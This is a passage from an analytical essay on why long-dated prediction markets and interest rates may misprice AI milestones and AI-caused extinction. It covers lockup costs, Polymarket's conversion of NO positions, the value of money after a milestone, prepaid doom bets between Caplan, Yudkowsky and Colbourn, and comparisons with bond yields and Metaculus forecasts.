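So far the evidence is mostly what traders say they do. When free loans temporarily disappeared around the start of 2026, the trader with 126,000 mana in loans began requiring a 4% expected profit before betting, up from 1.8%. Another, on learning that margin loans now required a subscription, wrote, "I guess I'll just stop trading long-term." These are only two committed users, both annoyed about a rule change, but they reacted as the no-trade band predicts.

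## If waiting cost nothing, would the price be the probability of an AI milestone?

Interest and loans lower the cost of waiting for a contract to pay out. Platforms could lower it in other ways, and Polymarket has one that should work well on certain AI questions. But even if waiting cost nothing, the price could differ from the probability, because an AI milestone may change what the winnings are worth.

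### Other ways to make waiting cheaper

A platform could invest the stakes and pass the proceeds to the winner. If it held every dollar in Treasury bills at 4%, a winning four-year contract would pay $1.17, and anyone whose alternative was a 4% bond would lose nothing by waiting. For a trader who could earn 10% in an index fund, the no-trade band would narrow from 32 cents to 20, about as much as with 4% interest on positions. Unlike that interest, the winner's earnings would not shrink if the market price fell before the contract resolved.

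Putting the stakes in an index fund would also close the band for that trader, but it would expose every bettor to the stock market. Long Bets, a site where people stake money for charity on long-term predictions, puts the stakes in a mutual fund and gives half the growth to the Long Now Foundation, which runs the site, according to the rules quoted in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. In a market with those terms, an index-fund investor would still have a four-year band of 17 cents if the fund earned 10% a year.

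Another option is a contract on a long-dated market's price at a nearer date, which Manifold's team suggested in 2022. A Manifold user later asked whether a market on AI extinction would be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than its September 2023 level of 21%. Accrue lists this contract at 12%, with 21 traders. Because the contract was a three-year bet, it did little to shorten the wait.

A shorter contract would have a different weakness, because it rewards traders for predicting the later price, including any distortion in it. If lockup keeps the price of a 5% chance at 11.5 cents, traders profit by forecasting 11.5 cents. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* compares long-term markets to Manifold's "stonks", which never resolve, so the only reliable way to profit is to guess how other people will trade.

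Fees on idle balances are easy to avoid. On a real-money exchange, customers would withdraw their cash. Play-money users can't do that, but they could buy equal amounts of YES and NO, which would avoid the fee without adding any information to the price.

### Turning NO positions into cash

Polymarket's method applies to questions with several possible answers, only one of which can be right. Suppose a market asks when an AI milestone will arrive and offers five specific years and "later". Someone who holds NO on all five years is certain to win at least four of those bets. Polymarket lets that person immediately exchange the five NOs for $4 and a YES on "later".

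Now suppose everyone is sure the answer is "later", but none of the contracts will settle for four years. At an outside return of 4%, a NO on any of the five years would be worth 85.5 cents without conversion. With it, the five NOs are worth $4 in cash plus a YES worth 85.5 cents, or 97.1 cents each. For a question with n answers, Gebele and Matthes give the price of a near-certain NO as

1 − (1 − D)/(n − 1).

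Conversion lowers the most that the five wrong years can cost in total from about 73 cents, or 14.5 cents each, to 14.5 cents. It doesn't correct the favourite's price, so a YES on "later" can still trade at 85.5 cents. When several years are plausible, conversion stops the six YES prices from adding up to more than $1, but it can't ensure that each price is right.

When a question has only two answers, the formula gives D, so a plain "by 2030?" contract gains nothing. A platform that wanted better long-dated AI prices could replace that contract with a list of years.

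Gebele and Matthes checked the prediction by comparing the highest prices of near-certain Polymarket contracts in each week before the end date. Contracts that allowed conversion traded closer to $1 over most waiting periods. Contracts from events with six to eight answers also traded closer to $1 than those from events with three to five, as the formula implies. Part of this pattern may arise because longer lists of answers probably contain more hopeless ones. Still, this evidence is better than the comparison between Polymarket and Kalshi, because all these contracts trade on one platform.

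A 1% conversion fee would weaken the effect slightly, lowering the 97.1 cents to 96.1. Gebele and Matthes think Polymarket's 4% holding reward would help more on contracts that don't allow conversion, because conversion already frees most of the stake.

### What a dollar is worth after the milestone

Even with no cost of waiting, a trader has to consider what the payout will be worth in the future where it arrives. Let k be the value of an extra dollar if the milestone happens, divided by its value if the milestone doesn't happen. A trader who puts the probability at q and buys YES at price p gains 1 − p dollars if right, each worth k, and loses p dollars if wrong. The trader breaks even when qk(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which gives

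p = qk / (qk + 1 − q).

| Belief | Money worth a tenth as much | Money worth half as much | Money worth the same | Money worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5¢ | 2.6¢ | 5¢ | 9.5¢ |
| 30% | 4¢ | 18¢ | 30¢ | 46¢ |
| 70% | 19¢ | 54¢ | 70¢ | 82¢ |

A NO share breaks even at the same price, so this problem doesn't create a range of prices at which nobody would trade. Traders who all believe the probability is 30% could trade heavily at 18 cents. Interest wouldn't correct the price, because it adds the same number of dollars whether or not the milestone happens.

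An extra dollar might be worth less after the milestone because everyone would be richer. Economists often assume that it is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. If AI raised economic growth from 1.8% to 30% a year, in just under three years people would be spending twice what they otherwise would have. A contract that paid on the day of the breakthrough would pay before most of that growth, so its price would be discounted less than that of a contract that paid years later.

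The same assumption makes a dollar worth twice as much after the milestone to a translator who expects AI to halve their income. That translator could believe the probability is 30% and still pay up to 46 cents for YES, as insurance against lost wages. Someone with a large holding of AI shares would gladly sell them YES, even if the two agreed on the probability. The price would then depend partly on which kind of trader brought more money.

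The size of the effect depends on the milestone. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI could pay out without anybody's income changing, so k is probably close to 1. For a contract on AI doing most paid work, k could be well above or well below 1. A bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has the same ambiguity. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. One way Karnofsky could win the $5,000 is through a fourfold rise in world output, after which the money might matter much less to him.

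Holding the stakes in an index fund would change this distortion, and for some traders remove it. Suppose the contract pays one share of the fund, and the milestone doubles the fund's value. For an investor who becomes twice as rich, each dollar matters half as much but each share is worth twice as many dollars. These effects cancel, so the investor's break-even price is 0.3 shares, matching their 30% belief. For the translator, each dollar matters twice as much and each share is also worth twice as many dollars, so the break-even price rises to 0.63 shares.

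### When nobody can collect

For human extinction, k is zero, and the formula gives a price of zero however likely extinction is. Nobody would be alive to collect on a YES contract, so a NO contract pays in every future where anyone can collect.

Manifold's prices on extinction have nevertheless been well above zero. PlayMoney's developer recalls that around 2023 a market priced the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%. By about early 2025, *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports, Martin Randall's market on the same question stood at 5%. Lockup helps explain why sceptics did not push it lower, since buying NO at 95% returned only about 1% a year until 2030. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck argues that such markets "trade more like opinion polls" because YES holders can't win and NO holders can earn more elsewhere. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*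 similarly calls them "mana-weighted polls".

These markets are not very consistent polls. The creator of *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* noticed that the market, which covers every cause, was trading below the one on extinction by AI alone. The creator also argued that rewarding accuracy, usually the strength of prediction markets, does harm on such questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is likely, tried to get round the problem. His market asks about extinction before 2030 but is due to resolve as "N/A" in 2027, so someone who buys YES can profit if the price rises before then. It stood at 13% when Randall's stood at 5%. This gives believers a reason to trade, but it removes the final payout that would normally discipline the price. A trader needs to know only what other people will think by 2027. (This was also the market behind the three-year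 contract on whether the price would exceed 21%.)

Scrooge McDuck's alternative was to open markets on smaller AI disasters, which would leave survivors to collect their winnings, and to infer the risk of larger disasters from those prices. At the time of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, these markets implied a 55% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people and a 56% chance of one that kills at least 10,000. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, so the inconsistency may have come from a lack of interest more than a flaw in the idea.

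### Paying the pessimist in advance

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist receives the money first. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

This removes the problem of collecting after extinction but brings back the cost of waiting. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. If both men could earn 2% a year after inflation elsewhere, the terms would favour Yudkowsky only if he thought the chance of extinction was above 35%. If they could earn 5.5%, the terms would favour him at any chance above zero.

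The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from an ordinary loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either. Another reader pointed out that Caplan also faced the risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on human survival.

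Greg Colbourn has since taken the pessimist's side twice. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes the first bet, made in 2024, in which his opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI and Colbourn promised to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Those terms amount to borrowing at around 20% a year after inflation, which makes financial sense only for someone who thinks extinction very likely or has few other ways to borrow.

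A commenter on Colbourn's 2024 bet argued that he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. He also said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the risk. The repayment terms are therefore weak evidence of the probability he had in mind.

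Such bets are also hard to scale up. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, but he had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. If he had set aside €20,000 to guarantee the repayment, he would have locked up twice as much as he received. Prepayment therefore helps the pessimist only if the optimist trusts them to repay money they have already spent.

### Do interest rates already contain the answer?

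Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for a forecast in the much larger market for government bonds. People have less reason to save if they expect to be dead or far richer by the time they would spend the money. Either belief should reduce saving and push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If AI changes the value of money, a prediction market's price misstates the probability, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use bonds to try to measure that change.

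Under Chow and colleagues' basic assumptions, the real interest rate equals the growth rate plus one percentage point. Growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and AI-driven growth of 30% gives 31%. To allow for uncertainty, they used AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's timeline, in which the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 2% and rises to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. Their model then gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never came.

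The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to that rate, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further away than many forecasters thought or bond investors were making an enormous mistake. Later in 2023, they turned the argument into an academic paper with new empirical evidence.

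The argument works much better against confident predictions than against moderate ones. Suppose investors see a 30% chance that AI will make a 30-year bond's payout worthless to them, through either extinction or abundance. They would pay 30% less for the bond, which would raise its annual yield by only about 1.2 percentage points. That change would be very hard to pick out, because the 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues themselves thought the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

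Fear of unemployment, however, could lower interest rates. The translator who would buy YES as insurance might also save more, and rates fall when many people do that. Chow and colleagues accept that disasters short of extinction may have this effect. They also accept that rates would rise less if only a few people expected to get rich, though they argue that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices.

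There is almost no direct evidence about extinction, and the best evidence cited concerns individual deaths. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't support any particular estimate of how much a shared risk of extinction would raise interest rates.

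If bond investors are wrong, traders who expect transformative AI can bet on rising rates. But they profit only if other investors change their minds before the world ends, as with Yudkowsky's market. Borrowing avoids that condition. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay $5 on average. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily for this reason. Believers may lack conviction, but Colbourn's difficulties suggest that some can't borrow cheaply.

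Bonds are at best a rough check on the price of a contract that resolves by 2030. An AI system could pass a difficult test, or a company could announce AGI, years before either event affected anyone's spending. The rates Chow and colleagues analysed are also from 2022, so they don't reflect what investors have learned from AI progress since then.

### Forecasts without a stake

Metaculus avoids lockup because its forecasters don't put up any money. AI Impacts describes it as a reputation-based system that scores each person's predictions over time and combines them into a community forecast, giving some people more weight than others. Because forecasts don't pay out, nobody uses them as insurance against losing a job.

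Forecasters who stake nothing also earn no profit from correcting a mistake. Their influence depends on the site's formula, as in PlayMoney's proposal. PlayMoney's developer complained in 2024 that the formulas on such platforms were often opaque and slow to update. Forecasters also still have to wait until 2040 to be scored on a correct forecast about 2040.

Their forecasts can also contradict each other. The creator of Manifold's extinction market multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of an early form of AGI to the chance that a collapse in population ends in extinction, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade. The forecast on another Metaculus question was 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100. The five questions didn't match up exactly, so the multiplication was approximate. But a trader who saw such a gap between two liquid markets could try to profit from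 it, whereas on Metaculus it can persist until enough people revise their forecasts.

Removing money doesn't solve the extinction problem either. Metaculus can score an extinction forecast only if people survive, so a forecaster who cares about their score should give extinction a probability close to zero, whatever they believe.

For other AI milestones, it is useful to compare the market price with a forecast made without money at stake, which doesn't share the market's main distortions. If a long-dated contract trades at 12 cents while Metaculus gives 4%, a plausible reason for the gap is that traders must lock up their money until the contract resolves. But the two questions need the same wording, and on AI they often differ. For example, the Metaculus question on the arrival of the first general AI system has criteria that don't match what most people would call AGI.
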